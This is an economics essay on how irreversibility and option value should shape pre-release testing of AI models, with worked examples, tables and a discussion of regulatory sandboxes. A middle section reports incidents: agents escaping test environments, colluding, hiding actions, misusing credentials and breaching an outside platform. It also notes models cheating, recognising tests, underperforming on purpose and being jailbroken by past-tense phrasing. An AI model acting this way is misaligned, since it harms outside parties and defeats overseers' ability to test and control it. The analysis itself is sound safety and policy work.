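Learning by doing can also speed up an irreversible release. If the chance of harm were 11%, a developer who could not learn would never publish, because publishing would lose 0.10 a period on average. A developer who learns from use should publish at about 45% scale, which is worth 0.10 in total. Gans concludes that learning by doing makes an optimistic planner more cautious about irreversible adoption and a pessimistic one bolder. In this example, the bolder range is narrow, from a 10% chance of harm to just under 12%, and above that the developer should never publish.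 The upper limit in the draft is 14% because its calculation leaves out the comparison with not adopting at all.

Gans makes a persuasive case that some harms show up only in use. Laboratory tests work well when people will use a product much as the testers did, as with drugs or building materials. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. Testers might find that AI makes school assessment harder but miss that, over a longer period, pupils also gain new ways to learn. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the argument for general readers, gives misinformation and the replacement of workers as further examples.

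These examples are all slow and widespread harms. Gans says that the recent calls for regulation mostly concern harms like those of earlier information technology, and the model fits them because withdrawing the technology ends the damage. An engineered epidemic would not end when the developer switched off the AI system. If the damage a harmful system does in the first period continues in the second, even after the developer withdraws it, the reversible release is worth 0.74 instead of 1.34, which is less than the 0.94 from waiting for the researchers.

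Gans also considers money spent on repairing harm, such as better cyber-security or more generous social security. When use is the source of information, repair partly substitutes for learning, because a society that can repair a harm cheaply has less need to discover it early. If repair halved the damage in the release example, the loss the developer could avoid by learning the truth would fall from 0.54 to 0.24.

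### Learning from use and from time together

Real developers learn from both research and release. Suppose that research during the first period would expose a harmful model with some probability, whatever the developer does, and that a release would separately expose it with a probability equal to the share of users it reaches. Without the research, the best first release reaches 87% of users. If the research would catch half of harmful models, that falls to 74%, and if it would catch 80%, to 35%. If it would catch 87% or more, the developer should release nothing in the first period. So testing is a strong reason to hold back an irreversible release only if the tests are very good.

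*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) builds both kinds of learning into a more general model. A firm chooses how far to scale up a technology at each date and can never scale it back down. People learn about the dangers as the scale grows and as time passes. Unlike the calculation above, the model does not assume that these two sources of learning are independent. A side effect might appear only after the technology has been in wide use for some time, and later news can change how people interpret earlier results.

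The firm in the model is more willing to take risks than society is, either because it does not bear all the harm or because it would receive an outsized share of the gains. It knows at least as much as the regulator, and the regulator can't tell how much more it knows. The regulator can tax or restrict the firm in any way that depends on how the scale has grown so far.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that one simple policy gives society the best worst-case result. The regulator works out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology and had only its own information, then makes that path a ceiling for the firm. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an adaptive speed limit, because the ceiling moves as the regulator learns. In the release example, with research that catches half of harmful models, the ceiling would be 74% in the first period and, if nothing bad came to light, 100% in the second.

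The proof starts with a firm that knows nothing the regulator doesn't. Society can then do no better than to have the regulator choose the path itself, so no policy can guarantee a better outcome than that path. The harder step is showing that the speed limit always does at least as well. A firm might go slower than the limit because it has private bad news, or because it expects news and wants to keep the chance to stop, which is the option value of the first view. Because the firm minds harm less than society does, any reason strong enough to slow the firm is also strong enough for society, so the firm's restraint is good for society.

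A fixed ceiling would be a worse policy because it would not adjust to what people learn from the passage of time. Of the policies with this guarantee, only the speed limit would give the regulator no reason to abandon it later.

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open how high the ceiling should be, who should set it and how anyone would enforce it. Looking back from June 2026, they think the 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause the largest AI experiments was premature, because later systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling them up. That experience is some evidence for learning by doing, but a decision that turned out well may still have been a mistake. In the release example, waiting is the right choice even though an immediate release would do no harm 94 times out of 100.

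### Staged release and pilots

A developer can also release a model to a small group first and expand if nothing goes wrong. Guerreiro and colleagues treat this as a beta test. The chance of learning about the model rises with the number of testers until it reaches certainty, and the first testers add more than later ones. So when the expected harm of a full release outweighs its benefits, running some test is nearly always better than shelving the model. The best test is larger when the information is worth more later, and smaller when each tester adds a larger expected loss.

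This result depends on the developer being able to withdraw the model after the test. Guerreiro and colleagues model an irreversible release by giving the second period no weight, which leaves a test with no value. They also allow short-run harms to differ from long-run harms, so even a successful test leaves some uncertainty.

A developer left to itself would run too large a test, because it is more optimistic than society and ignores most of the harm to others. Taxes on harm would not fully correct this, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little tax and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic the developer is. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend a two-stage approval, in which the regulator either permits release or requires a limited test and decides based on the results. They cite Project Glasswing, the restricted release of the Claude Mythos model that Anthropic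 announced in April 2026, as a counterexample to the earlier view that firms were unlikely to restrict a release to learn about its risks to society. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, also recommends small experiments over a pause, so that people find the harms while they can still limit them.

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, the model of how companies adopt AI, a pilot is better than waiting only if what it teaches is worth more than it costs. The lessons also have to apply at full scale, and for some AI harms they will not. Suppose a developer gives an AI model to 10,000 people. If it harms one user in a thousand, the pilot will produce about ten cases, and the developer will almost certainly notice. If one user in a million would try to misuse it to make a weapon, the chance that the pilot includes such a person is about 1%. A full release to 100 million people would include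 about a hundred. The pilot is even less informative if the developer chooses the participants, because it will choose people it trusts.

So Freeman's assumption is roughly right for common harms, which a small release reveals. The chance of seeing rare misuse grows almost in proportion to the number of users, as Gans assumes. A small release often cannot reveal the harms that people least want to discover through a wide release.

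### When a single error is final

In these models, a mistake can do only limited harm. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) instead studies learning when one mistake could outweigh all later gains. In each round, an agent faces a situation and either acts, using a policy it already has, or abstains. Abstaining always earns zero and doesn't show the agent what acting would have done, so all learning depends on acting. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

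The agent knows that acting has a good result in one familiar situation and that similar situations have similar results. The possible loss is small near the familiar situation and grows with distance from it. Liaw and Plaut judge an agent by its regret, which is how much less it earns than if it had always made the better choice.

Liaw and Plaut prove that caution is necessary, because an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. Standard learning algorithms typically start by trying every option once, so they run this risk. Liaw and Plaut also prove that caution has limits, because no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret shrinks towards zero if every situation is far from the familiar one. An agent in that position must either risk disaster or abstain, and if it always abstains, it never learns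 whether acting would have earned it anything.

They offer an algorithm that works between these extremes. The agent acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and stops acting where the evidence shows that acting does harm. The region is larger for an agent that will run longer, because a longer run can absorb larger mistakes. If the kinds of situation do not change over time, the average regret shrinks towards zero. The guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of features needed to describe a situation, so it would be of little use for a language model that answers questions on any subject.

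The result still supports opening up a model's uses in stages, starting where the worst outcome is tolerable and expanding from there. For example, a developer would release a coding assistant before a tool for designing viruses. If no use is safe to start with, the developer cannot learn safely by releasing the model and needs another source of information.

### Where information about AI harms has come from

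Fisher and Hanemann thought that where information comes from is an empirical question. The record of AI incidents gives part of the answer for 2025 and 2026, though most of that record is what companies chose to publish.

OpenAI's account of its own agents is the most detailed. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026), the company reported in August 2026 that agents had broken into its systems during internal tests. Some had escaped restricted testing environments, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they were doing. This behaviour culminated in July in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and software. OpenAI saw the behaviour before release, but the tests had already harmed an outside organisation. An agent that can reach the internet during a test is already partly released, so a developer cannot assume that laboratory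 testing poses no risk to others.

In September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that unreleased models hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online during training and evaluation. These cases count against the claim that only release is informative, because they suggest that a developer that watches its agents closely can see a good deal of misbehaviour before any customer does.

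Other cases came to light late, or through people outside OpenAI. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had been almost dormant for a decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI had not told the public about the posts, and said it had thought the episode similar to others it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) describes four further cases, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

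Delays like these weaken the argument for learning by release, because release helps only when somebody is looking for the harm and reports it. In Gans's model, the planner sees the alarm before the second period begins. If the developer would instead recognise only half of harmful models in time, the reversible option in the release example is worth 1.07 instead of 1.34. If it would recognise fewer than about a quarter, that option is worth less than the 0.94 from waiting for reliable researchers.

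Fortune (2026) reports that the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. The European Commission confirmed it had received a report about the wiki. No American law requires OpenAI to disclose such incidents. OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misbehaviour in training, evaluation or deployment.

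A good deal of information also comes from the period between testing and release, when a company's staff or a few early users work with a model. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an evaluator's catalogue, lists 24 incidents from public documents and concludes that most happened in real use. Anthropic's system cards account for 21 of the 24, and 13 of those 21 concern Mythos Preview. Developers normally publish these reports when they release a model, so much of this use probably took place before general release. The evaluator also found more than 100 solutions in which a model had cheated. The catalogue leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, so it does not measure how much such tests reveal.

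Evidence from the general public is plentiful but hard to interpret. Oracore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* summarises a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, which found 698 incidents related to scheming, such as deceiving users or ignoring their instructions, in more than 180,000 transcripts shared on the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. The number of incidents rose almost fivefold in that time. Users do notice and publicise misbehaviour, but they share the strangest conversations, and more people were using agents each month, so the rise does not show how much more often the models misbehaved.

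The International AI Safety Report 2026 warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, a clean result is weaker evidence than it seems. This problem is probably most serious for tests of behaviour, such as whether an agent deceives its supervisor. It is less serious for tests of ability, because a skilled tester can push a model to do its best, although a model could still underperform on purpose.

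None of these cases was a permanent catastrophe, so they mostly show how people discover harms that they can survive and often repair. For those harms, the second view is largely right. A developer who can withdraw a model and who watches closely will learn much from a release that no test would have shown. But with an engineered epidemic, the first clear evidence from use could be the epidemic itself. Before that, use can provide only warnings, such as failed attempts and suspicious requests, and the developer has to learn the rest from laboratory tests. This is a reason to use scarce testing days on permanent harms, and it does not depend on an irreversibility premium. However, if testers could not recognise a dangerous model in the days they have, testing for the permanent harm first would use up those days and leave the developer no better informed.

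## From delaying a release to choosing a test

A planner can use the 1974 results to decide when to take an irreversible step, but a developer with a few testing days must decide what to find out first. In Arrow and Fisher's model, the information arrives by itself, and the planner only chooses whether to wait for it. Graham-Tomasi observed that the amount people learn depends on what they spend on research, and thought that models should treat that spending as a choice. Running a pre-release test is a choice of this kind.

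Testing also avoids the problem raised by the second view, that only release reveals the harm. The developer finds the harm before anyone outside has the model, so learning doesn't depend on release. The test's worth is therefore the value of information, which is the best average payoff with the test minus the best average payoff without it.

### What a perfect test is worth

In the release example, a model brings benefits of 1 in each of two periods, with a 6% chance of also doing damage of 10 in each. Suppose a test could show, before the first period, whether the model is harmful. The developer would publish a harmless model at once and gain 2, and would withhold a harmful one. The average payoff is 94% of 2, or 1.88. Whether the developer could withdraw the model later does not matter, because the developer would never publish a harmful one.

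The value of the test depends on what the developer would have done without it. If the developer cannot withdraw the model but researchers will have the answer by the second period, its best plan is to wait, which yields 0.94, so the test adds 0.94. If it has to publish now or never, it would publish, which yields 0.80, so the test adds 1.08. If it can withdraw the model, it would publish at once and correct any mistake later, which yields 1.34, so the test adds only 0.54.

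The gains of 0.94 and 0.54 come from different sources. A developer who would have waited was never going to publish a harmful model, so the test prevents no damage. It lets the developer get the first period's benefits from a harmless model, which waiting would have lost. A developer who would have published at once would get those benefits anyway. For that developer, the test avoids the net loss of 9 that a harmful model would have caused in the first period.

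Learning from a model's use after release can replace part of the test, but only if the developer can act on what it learns. If the developer could withdraw the model but would learn nothing from its use, it would leave the model out for both periods, which is worth 0.80, and the test would be worth 1.08. Learning from use would halve the value of the test to 0.54. If the developer has published the model to everyone and cannot withdraw it, learning from use prevents none of the damage, and the test is still worth 1.08.

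A lasting harm has much the same effect as an irreversible release. If the damage from the first period continues after the developer withdraws the model, the best plan without a test is again to wait for the researchers, and the test is worth 0.94.

The probability of harm determines how much irreversibility adds to the value of a perfect test. Below 5.3%, the developer would publish at once whether or not it could withdraw the model. A perfect test then prevents a loss of 18 if the release is irreversible and 9 if it is reversible, so irreversibility doubles the test's value. Above 10%, the developer would wait for the researchers in both cases, and irreversibility adds nothing.

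The doubling comes from the two periods in the example. In general, the multiplier is the time the harm would last if nobody could stop it, divided by the time it would last if somebody could. If a model were in use for a year and the developer would notice the harm and stop it within a month, a test for an unlikely harm would be worth twelve times as much for an irreversible release as for a reversible one. If the developer would take the whole year to notice, the test would be worth the same either way. The multiplier therefore reflects a larger lifetime loss, which a severity score may already include.

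### Tests that miss harmful models

Suppose instead that the test catches half of harmful models and never flags a harmless one. It will flag 3% of models. After a clean result, the chance that the model is harmful falls from 6% to about 3.1%, which is low enough for the developer to publish at once even if it can never withdraw the model. If it can't withdraw the model, its average payoff with the test is 1.34, and the test is worth 0.40. If it can, the payoff is 1.61, and the test is worth 0.27.

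| | Cannot withdraw, can wait for researchers | Cannot withdraw, now or never | Can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best payoff without a test | 0.94 | 0.80 | 1.34 |
| Payoff with a perfect test | 1.88 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| Worth of a perfect test | 0.94 | 1.08 | 0.54 |
| Payoff with a test that catches half | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.61 |
| Worth of a test that catches half | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

If the test catches a share c of harmful models, it is worth 0.54c for a release the developer can withdraw. For an irreversible release with researchers at work, it is worth 1.08c − 0.14, or nothing if this is negative. The 0.14 is what the developer gains by waiting, which it gives up if it publishes because of a clean result.

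A test that catches fewer than about 13% of harmful models is worth nothing before an irreversible release, because the developer would keep waiting even after a clean result and the researchers would find the harm anyway. Irreversibility makes a test less valuable if it catches fewer than about 26% of harmful models, and more valuable if it catches more.

False alarms reduce a test's value further because they lead the developer to hold back safe models. If the test that catches half of harmful models also flagged one harmless model in ten, its value would be about 0.31 before an irreversible release and 0.18 before a reversible one.

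### Why quasi-option value does not price a test

In the release example, quasi-option value is 0.54, which is also the value of a perfect test when the developer can withdraw the model. The two values are equal only because the two periods are alike. Quasi-option value is the second-period loss that later information prevents, whereas the test prevents a loss in the first period.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that quasi-option value is distinct from the value of information and at least as large. This is because quasi-option value, as Fisher and Hanemann noted, assumes that the developer holds the model back.

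The gap between the value of news and quasi-option value depends on the chance of harm. At 2%, a developer would publish the model whether or not it expected news, so news in the second period is worth nothing to it, although quasi-option value is 0.18. At 6%, the news is worth 0.14 and quasi-option value is 0.54. At 12%, the developer would hold the model back either way, and both values are 0.88.

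Hanemann's result applies to a choice between developing everything and developing nothing. Some of the conclusions change when development can be partial, as in a staged release.

All these figures are for news that arrives in the second period, but a pre-release test delivers it before the first. With a 6% chance of harm, a perfect pre-release test is worth 1.08 to a developer with no other source of information. The same result would be worth 0.14 if it arrived one period later, so having it immediately adds 0.94. A developer who set its testing budget by the quasi-option value of 0.54 would spend too little on a perfect early test and too much on late news.

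### A rule for scarce testing days

To compare tests for different harms, a developer can go through the results that each test might give. For each result, it compares the best action after seeing that result with the action it would have taken without the test. If the two are the same, that result adds nothing. The worth of the test is therefore the chance that the result changes the decision, times the average gain when it does. Dividing by cost gives a ranking:

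priority = loss avoided by testing now instead of later × chance that the result changes the decision ÷ cost of the test.

The loss is already an average over the cases in which the decision changes, so the developer should not multiply it again by the probability of harm. If the test catches half of harmful models and the developer can withdraw the release, the decision changes 3% of the time and each change avoids a loss of 9, which again gives 0.27. If the developer would otherwise have waited, only a clean result changes its decision, and the loss avoided comes mostly from delay.

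Irreversibility matters to the rule because it raises the value of testing for a harm now instead of later. If the developer could find and stop the harm after release, testing now prevents only the damage done before then, whereas it prevents all the damage from a harm that nobody could stop.

The time a test takes can outweigh this advantage. Suppose a developer can withdraw a model that may have two faults, each with a 1% chance. Both do damage of 10 in each period, but one stops when the developer withdraws the model and the other continues into the second period regardless. The stoppable fault would cause a net loss of 9 and the lasting fault a net loss of 19. A test for either fault catches half of the cases, so the tests are worth 0.045 and 0.095. If the test for the stoppable fault takes one day and the test for the lasting fault takes three, it is better to test for the stoppable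 fault first, because that test is worth 0.045 a day and the other about 0.032. If both tests took one day, it would be better to test for the lasting fault first.

Cost can also rule out testing altogether. Fisher and Hanemann pointed out in 1985 that information is not worth acquiring if it costs more than its expected value. This applies to irreversible harms as much as to any others.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tried a similar ranking on an AI agent that handles airline bookings. They scored each of 70 tasks for the consequences of failure, from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an irreversible action. Their method multiplied this score by the agent's estimated failure rate on the task, and updated the estimate after every trial. They replayed 824 recorded trials to see what each way of choosing tasks would have found.

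With a budget of 50 trials, their method found 86% of the weighted failures that a tester with perfect foresight could have found. Spreading the trials evenly found 25%, partly because a third of them went to tasks the agent never failed. Choosing tasks by failure rate alone found 67%, so most of the improvement came from learning where the agent fails. The method's advantage disappeared as the budget approached the full set of trials.

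This is good evidence for concentrating scarce trials, but it is not evidence for the weight of 5. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury chose the weights by rule and used the same weights to score the results, so a method that favoured irreversible actions was bound to do well. They also counted a failure again each time the agent repeated it, although a developer who has already decided to fix a fault gains little from seeing it again.

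Choosing the best use of each testing day separately can also go wrong. Suppose an evaluator has five days to divide between a model whose weights the developer will publish and a hosted model that the developer can withdraw. Each day on a model raises the share of harmful cases caught by 10 percentage points. The first day on the open model is worth nothing, because a test that catches 10% is below the 13% threshold, while a day on the hosted model is worth about 0.05. An evaluator who chose day by day would therefore spend all five days on the hosted model and gain 0.27, but spending them all on the open model would gain 0.40.

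*Capability-Gated Planning* (2026) found the same weakness in methods for choosing experiments. In its simulated task, a planner could run a weak experiment immediately or first build a capability that better experiments required. Building revealed nothing by itself, so methods that ranked options by expected information never chose it. The same could happen with dangerous-capability tests. Testers learn nothing from retraining a model to imitate an expert attacker until they have finished, yet the informative test may depend on it. The developer should therefore rank whole testing programmes, including the preparation.

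Testing early has its own drawback if the model is going to change. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, followed an AI agent that interviews job candidates and found that its reliability changed even between recorded updates. After about five weeks, the uncertainty in a forecast based on an old evaluation was as large as the biggest change they had seen after an update. The five-week figure is a rough estimate from a few sudden changes, but the finding suggests that a developer should not use its best testing days on an early version if it will have to repeat the test on the final one.

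### Irreversible harms that need no early test

The rule gives a harm no priority if any of its terms is zero, however permanent the harm would be. A term is zero, for example, when no test result would change what the developer does. Zhang and Esposito prove that an evaluation has no gross value if engineers cannot adjust repairs to its findings, for example because they have no time to make any or have already fixed the schedule. The same is true if repairs are free and the firm would make all of them anyway. Similarly, an AI company gains nothing from testing a model first if it will publish the model whatever the tests find, or if it always applies its strictest biological safeguards and would never relax them. If engineers already have findings they haven't acted on, the next day of work should go to repairs.

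This case is narrower than it seems, because few companies face only a choice between release and no release. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends testing a model both without its safeguards and with them. If the model has dangerous abilities but its safeguards make it refuse dangerous requests consistently, publishing its weights would be unsafe, but restricted access through the company's own servers may be acceptable. If the model still helps with such requests, the company needs stronger safeguards before any release. A test can therefore be worth running even when the company is certain to release the model in some form. Testing without safeguards first can also save time, because the safeguards have nothing to prevent if the model lacks the dangerous ability.

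A test can also be too weak to be useful to the developer. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Carroll, 2026) reports that most evaluations give limited evidence of how often a model will misbehave in use, because they cover too few situations, the situations are unlike real ones, and models can usually recognise them as tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that some error-prone models had scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones. It also describes how people could get past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. If a tester tried only the usual phrasing, a clean result would be weak evidence of what an attacker could obtain.

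Human graders add errors of their own. In the study of the interviewing agent, two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the agent's improvement of 0.53 over about five months. Raw scores levelled off when the stricter reviewer joined, although the agent was still improving.

A better test may be possible. Carroll's simulated deployments gave informative forecasts of how often models would misbehave after release, even when they started from public conversations instead of the company's private records. This probably works best for common misbehaviour. Ordinary conversations will contain very few attempts to make a weapon, so a simulation built from them would reveal little about that risk. If testers have no method that could recognise a dangerous model, the developer should use the days to develop one, or hold the model back, rather than run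 a test whose clean result would give it unjustified reassurance.

The dangerous ability may also be freely available already, and a test can avoid only the damage that this release would add. Suppose a harmful model would do damage of 10 a period, but 9.5 of that would happen anyway because attackers can use models that others have published. Releasing it would add damage of 0.5 and benefits of 1 a period, so the developer would publish even if it knew the model was harmful, and the test is worth nothing. If only half of the damage would happen anyway, a perfect test before a now-or-never release is worth 0.48, compared with 1.08 if none of it would.

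*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing first for the abilities that would make a critical difference to an attacker. In its cyberattack example, searching for public information about a target's infrastructure probably does not qualify, but helping skilled programmers carry out an attack does. The model's help has to be compared with what the same attackers could already do without it. Instructions that an expert can follow may be public even when the patient help a beginner needs is not. A developer that skips a test because attackers can already get similar help therefore needs some evidence that existing models help beginners as much as its own would.

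### Acting on the result

A test has its calculated value only if someone acts on the result, and a developer that bears little of the damage may not do so. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a two-stage approval in which the regulator allows a full release if the expected benefits are at least as large as the expected harms. Otherwise, it first requires a limited test, often called a sandbox.

In the release example, if the developer can withdraw the model, this policy would allow a full release at a 6% chance of harm and require a sandbox at 12%. If a sandbox with 1% of users were enough to reveal the harm, it would lose 0.002 on average in the first period and make the second period worth 0.88.

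Guerreiro and colleagues considered whether taxes could achieve the same result. A tax equal to the actual damage works if the developer and society agree about the risk, because the developer then weighs the harm as society does. But if society puts the chance of harm at 12% and the developer at 1%, the developer expects to pay 0.10 a period instead of 1.20, and releases the model to everyone.

The regulator could charge the developer in advance for the damage the regulator expects. If the charge is adjusted for how much of the harm the developer expects to bear, the developer makes the right decision in the second period. But the developer also chooses the size of the test in the first period, and an optimistic developer tests on too many people because it expects more profit from a favourable result. The regulator could correct this with a further tax if it knew how optimistic the developer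 was. Asking developers would not help, because the tax is lower for pessimists, so every developer would claim to be one. A single tax rate set for the average developer would make some tests too large and others too small.

A limit on the number of users avoids the problem. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society and wants a test at least as large as the best one, so each goes up to the limit. The regulator therefore needs only its own estimate of the risk. The limit also works under limited liability, meaning that a firm cannot pay more than it has. A tax on actual damage fails in that case, even when everyone agrees about the risk, because the firm ignores any damage beyond what it could pay. This matters most for the largest harms, such as an epidemic.

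Regulators use this approach in other fields. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced sandboxes for financial products in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have followed. American and German authorities run similar programmes for self-driving vehicles. For AI, the European Union's AI Act provides for sandboxes, while the United States relies more on holding developers liable after harm occurs. Guerreiro and colleagues think liability works reasonably well where developers know much more about the risks than regulators do and there is little disagreement between them.

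When nobody can withdraw the product, Guerreiro and colleagues give the second period no weight, so their policy becomes to approve the model if its expected benefits at least equal its expected harms and forbid it otherwise. Arrow, Fisher and Henry criticised this rule, which is based on averages. In the release example, the regulator would approve the model at a 6% chance of harm, which is worth 0.80, although waiting for the researchers is worth 0.94.

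Guerreiro and colleagues mention tests in which experts probe an AI model for weaknesses, but leave them out of their analysis for simplicity. For an irreversible release, such tests could replace the sandbox, because nobody outside needs the model while the experts work. If the experts catch half of harmful models, approval after a clean result is worth 1.34. If they catch fewer than 13%, the regulator should ignore the clean result and wait for the researchers.

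## Third view: a correct measure of severity already includes irreversibility

The rule for ranking tests begins with the loss that a test would avoid. On the third view, a developer should measure the lifetime loss and add no extra priority for irreversibility, because the lifetime figure already reflects how long the harm lasts. If the developer counts only the first week of an epidemic, it leaves out most of the damage, and extra priority for irreversibility might make up for some of that omission.

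### What Freeman and his critics agreed on

Economists settled much of this in the exchange that followed Freeman's 1984 article. Freeman called quasi-option value "not a magnitude which can be estimated separately" and held that it is a result of a well-structured decision analysis, not an input to it. In their 1985 reply, Fisher and Hanemann disputed much of the article but agreed with him on this point.

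They objected that Freeman had mistaken the net advantage of preserving the land for quasi-option value, and so concluded that quasi-option value could be negative. In the release example with a 2% chance of harm, the net advantage of waiting is negative, but quasi-option value is not.

Fisher and Hanemann argue that quasi-option value corrects the mistake of relying on averages when a decision could wait for new information. An analyst who has not made that mistake does not need the correction. Quasi-option value is therefore not a further benefit to add to the others, as an analyst would add the value of a canyon to its visitors and the value that people who will never go may place on its existence.

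Fisher and Hanemann express the correction as a tax on the irreversible step. With a 6% chance of harm, a developer who ignores the researchers' coming report values publishing at 0.80 and waiting at 0.40, and so publishes. A tax of 0.54, the quasi-option value, lowers the value of publishing to 0.26, so waiting is better by 0.14 and the developer waits. A developer who allowed for the report would find the same difference without a tax, valuing waiting at 0.94 and publishing at 0.80.

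The tax does harm if the developer applies it to a calculation that is already right. Suppose the chance of harm is 4%. Publishing is worth 1.20 and waiting for the report is worth 0.96, so the developer should publish. Quasi-option value is 0.36. A developer who has already allowed for the report, and then subtracts another 0.36 because the release is irreversible, values publishing at 0.84 and waits, losing 0.24 on average. This developer would hold back any model with more than about a 3.6% chance of being harmful, when the right limit is 5.3%.

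Fisher and Hanemann add the condition that the analyst must properly account for what people will learn. A table that multiplies probability by severity does not do this, so Freeman's point does not guarantee that existing risk scores are complete. But if something is missing, it belongs in the calculation of what waiting or testing is worth, and a general bonus for permanent harms would be a poor substitute.

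### Two meanings of an irreversible harm

People who want the bonus may have something else in mind. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguishes two meanings of irreversibility. One is a lost option, where society has given up flexibility it might have wanted once it knew more. Sunstein thinks this fits climate change. The other is a loss unlike other losses, such as the extinction of a species, which no amount of money seems to replace. He also remarks that time runs one way, so in a sense every loss is irreversible.

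Neither idea supports a separate premium for irreversibility. Lost options matter to the decision, so a developer should count them when comparing the release of a model with waiting or testing, and should count the gravity of a loss as part of the harm's severity. A developer who has done both has already accounted for everything that "irreversible" describes.

The third view needs a single figure for the lifetime loss, so the idea of a loss unlike any other is still awkward for it. Some people will not put deaths and dollars on one scale. But a developer with five testing days has to choose between harms, and its choice implies some comparison even if nobody writes it down. The developer could decide that deaths always come before money. That rule puts a weight on a kind of harm, so it applies equally to ten deaths from bad medical advice and ten deaths from a released pathogen, all of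 which are irreversible. The pathogen comes first because it might kill millions, which the severity score already counts.

### Counting the same damage twice

In the release example, a harmful model causes a lifetime loss of 10 if the developer can withdraw it after the first period, and 20 if nobody can. With a 6% chance of harm, the previous section's method gives a perfect test a value of 0.54 in the reversible case and 0.94 in the irreversible case, which is 1.74 times as much.

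Scoring by lifetime loss gives the irreversible harm twice as much, which is slightly too much. A developer who then doubles the score because the harm is irreversible gives it four times as much. This counts irreversibility twice, since the 20 is larger than the 10 only because nobody can stop the damage.

The true ratio is less than 2 because a developer that cannot withdraw the model can wait for the researchers instead, and waiting matters more as harm becomes more likely.

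| Probability that the model is harmful | 2% | 6% | 8% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of a perfect test, cannot withdraw | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Worth of a perfect test, can withdraw | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| True ratio | 2.00 | 1.74 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| Ratio by lifetime loss | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ratio by lifetime loss, doubled again | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Lifetime loss gives the right ratio when harm is unlikely, but too high a ratio when harm is more likely. Because the ratio is never too low here, adding a premium can only make the ranking worse. How unlikely the harm must be depends on its size. With damage of 1,000 a period, the ratio of 2 is exact only if the probability of harm is below about 0.05%.

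Double counting matters only if it changes the order of the tests. Suppose a developer has time for one test. One possible harm would be permanent, with a lifetime loss of 20. Another could be stopped, but only after causing a loss of 30. Each has a 1% chance, and either test would catch half of the cases. Leaving aside the model's benefits, testing for the permanent harm avoids an average loss of 0.10, and testing for the other avoids 0.15. If the developer doubles the permanent harm's score to 40, it runs the wrong test and avoids a third less loss than it could have. Doubling the score reverses the order exactly when the stoppable harm's lifetime loss is between one and two times that of the permanent harm.

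### Two harms with the same total

A cleaner check is whether irreversibility still adds priority when both harms have the same lifetime loss. Suppose each does damage of 10 in total. The stoppable harm does all of it in the first period and ends when the developer withdraws the model, as before. The irreversible harm does damage of 5 in each of the two periods, and the developer can't withdraw the model.

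With a 6% chance of the irreversible harm, publishing at once is worth 1.40 and waiting is worth 0.94. A perfect test raises the payoff to 1.88, so the test is worth 0.48. The test for the stoppable harm is worth 0.54, so the irreversible harm no longer has a premium and ranks slightly lower.

The difference of 0.06 comes from the benefits. A harmful model that nobody can withdraw keeps producing its benefit of 1 in the second period, and 6% of 1 is 0.06. If the developer can withdraw the model but the damage of 5 continues, the benefit stops and the test is worth exactly 0.54. So irreversibility, whether of the release or of the harm, adds nothing to the value of the test once the totals are equal.

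This view may not match people's instincts. Many people would want to prevent a leak of medical records that troubles patients a little for the rest of their lives before a cyberattack that closes a city's hospitals for a month, even after an analyst told them that the total harm was equal. Perhaps they doubt the totals, since decades of small harms are easy to underestimate. Perhaps they are reacting to how little anyone knows about the chances, which is the subject of the fourth view. On the third view, either reaction is a reason to revise the estimate or discuss the uncertainty, not to double the leak's score.

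### When a separate factor is right

This argument assumes that the severity score measures lifetime loss, but many scores do not. If a developer records only the damage per period, both harms in the release example score 10, although the irreversible one will do twice as much damage in total. Doubling the irreversible harm's score then corrects the error. The same holds for a score based on the worst moment of a harm, such as the number of people without power at the height of a blackout.

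The right factor is rarely two. Like the multiplier for the value of a test, it depends on how much longer one harm lasts than the other. At a discount rate of 4%, which Acemoglu and Lensman use, a permanent harm that does 1 unit of damage a year has a total of about 25. A harm that does the same annual damage but takes a year to repair has a total of 1, so the permanent harm should weigh 25 times as much. At a discount rate of 1%, it should weigh 100 times as much. A developer that scores harms by their annual damage and adds a flat premium of two would badly underweight the permanent ones. People disagree about discount rates, and they can argue about them more usefully if the rate is stated explicitly than if it is implicit in a round multiplier.

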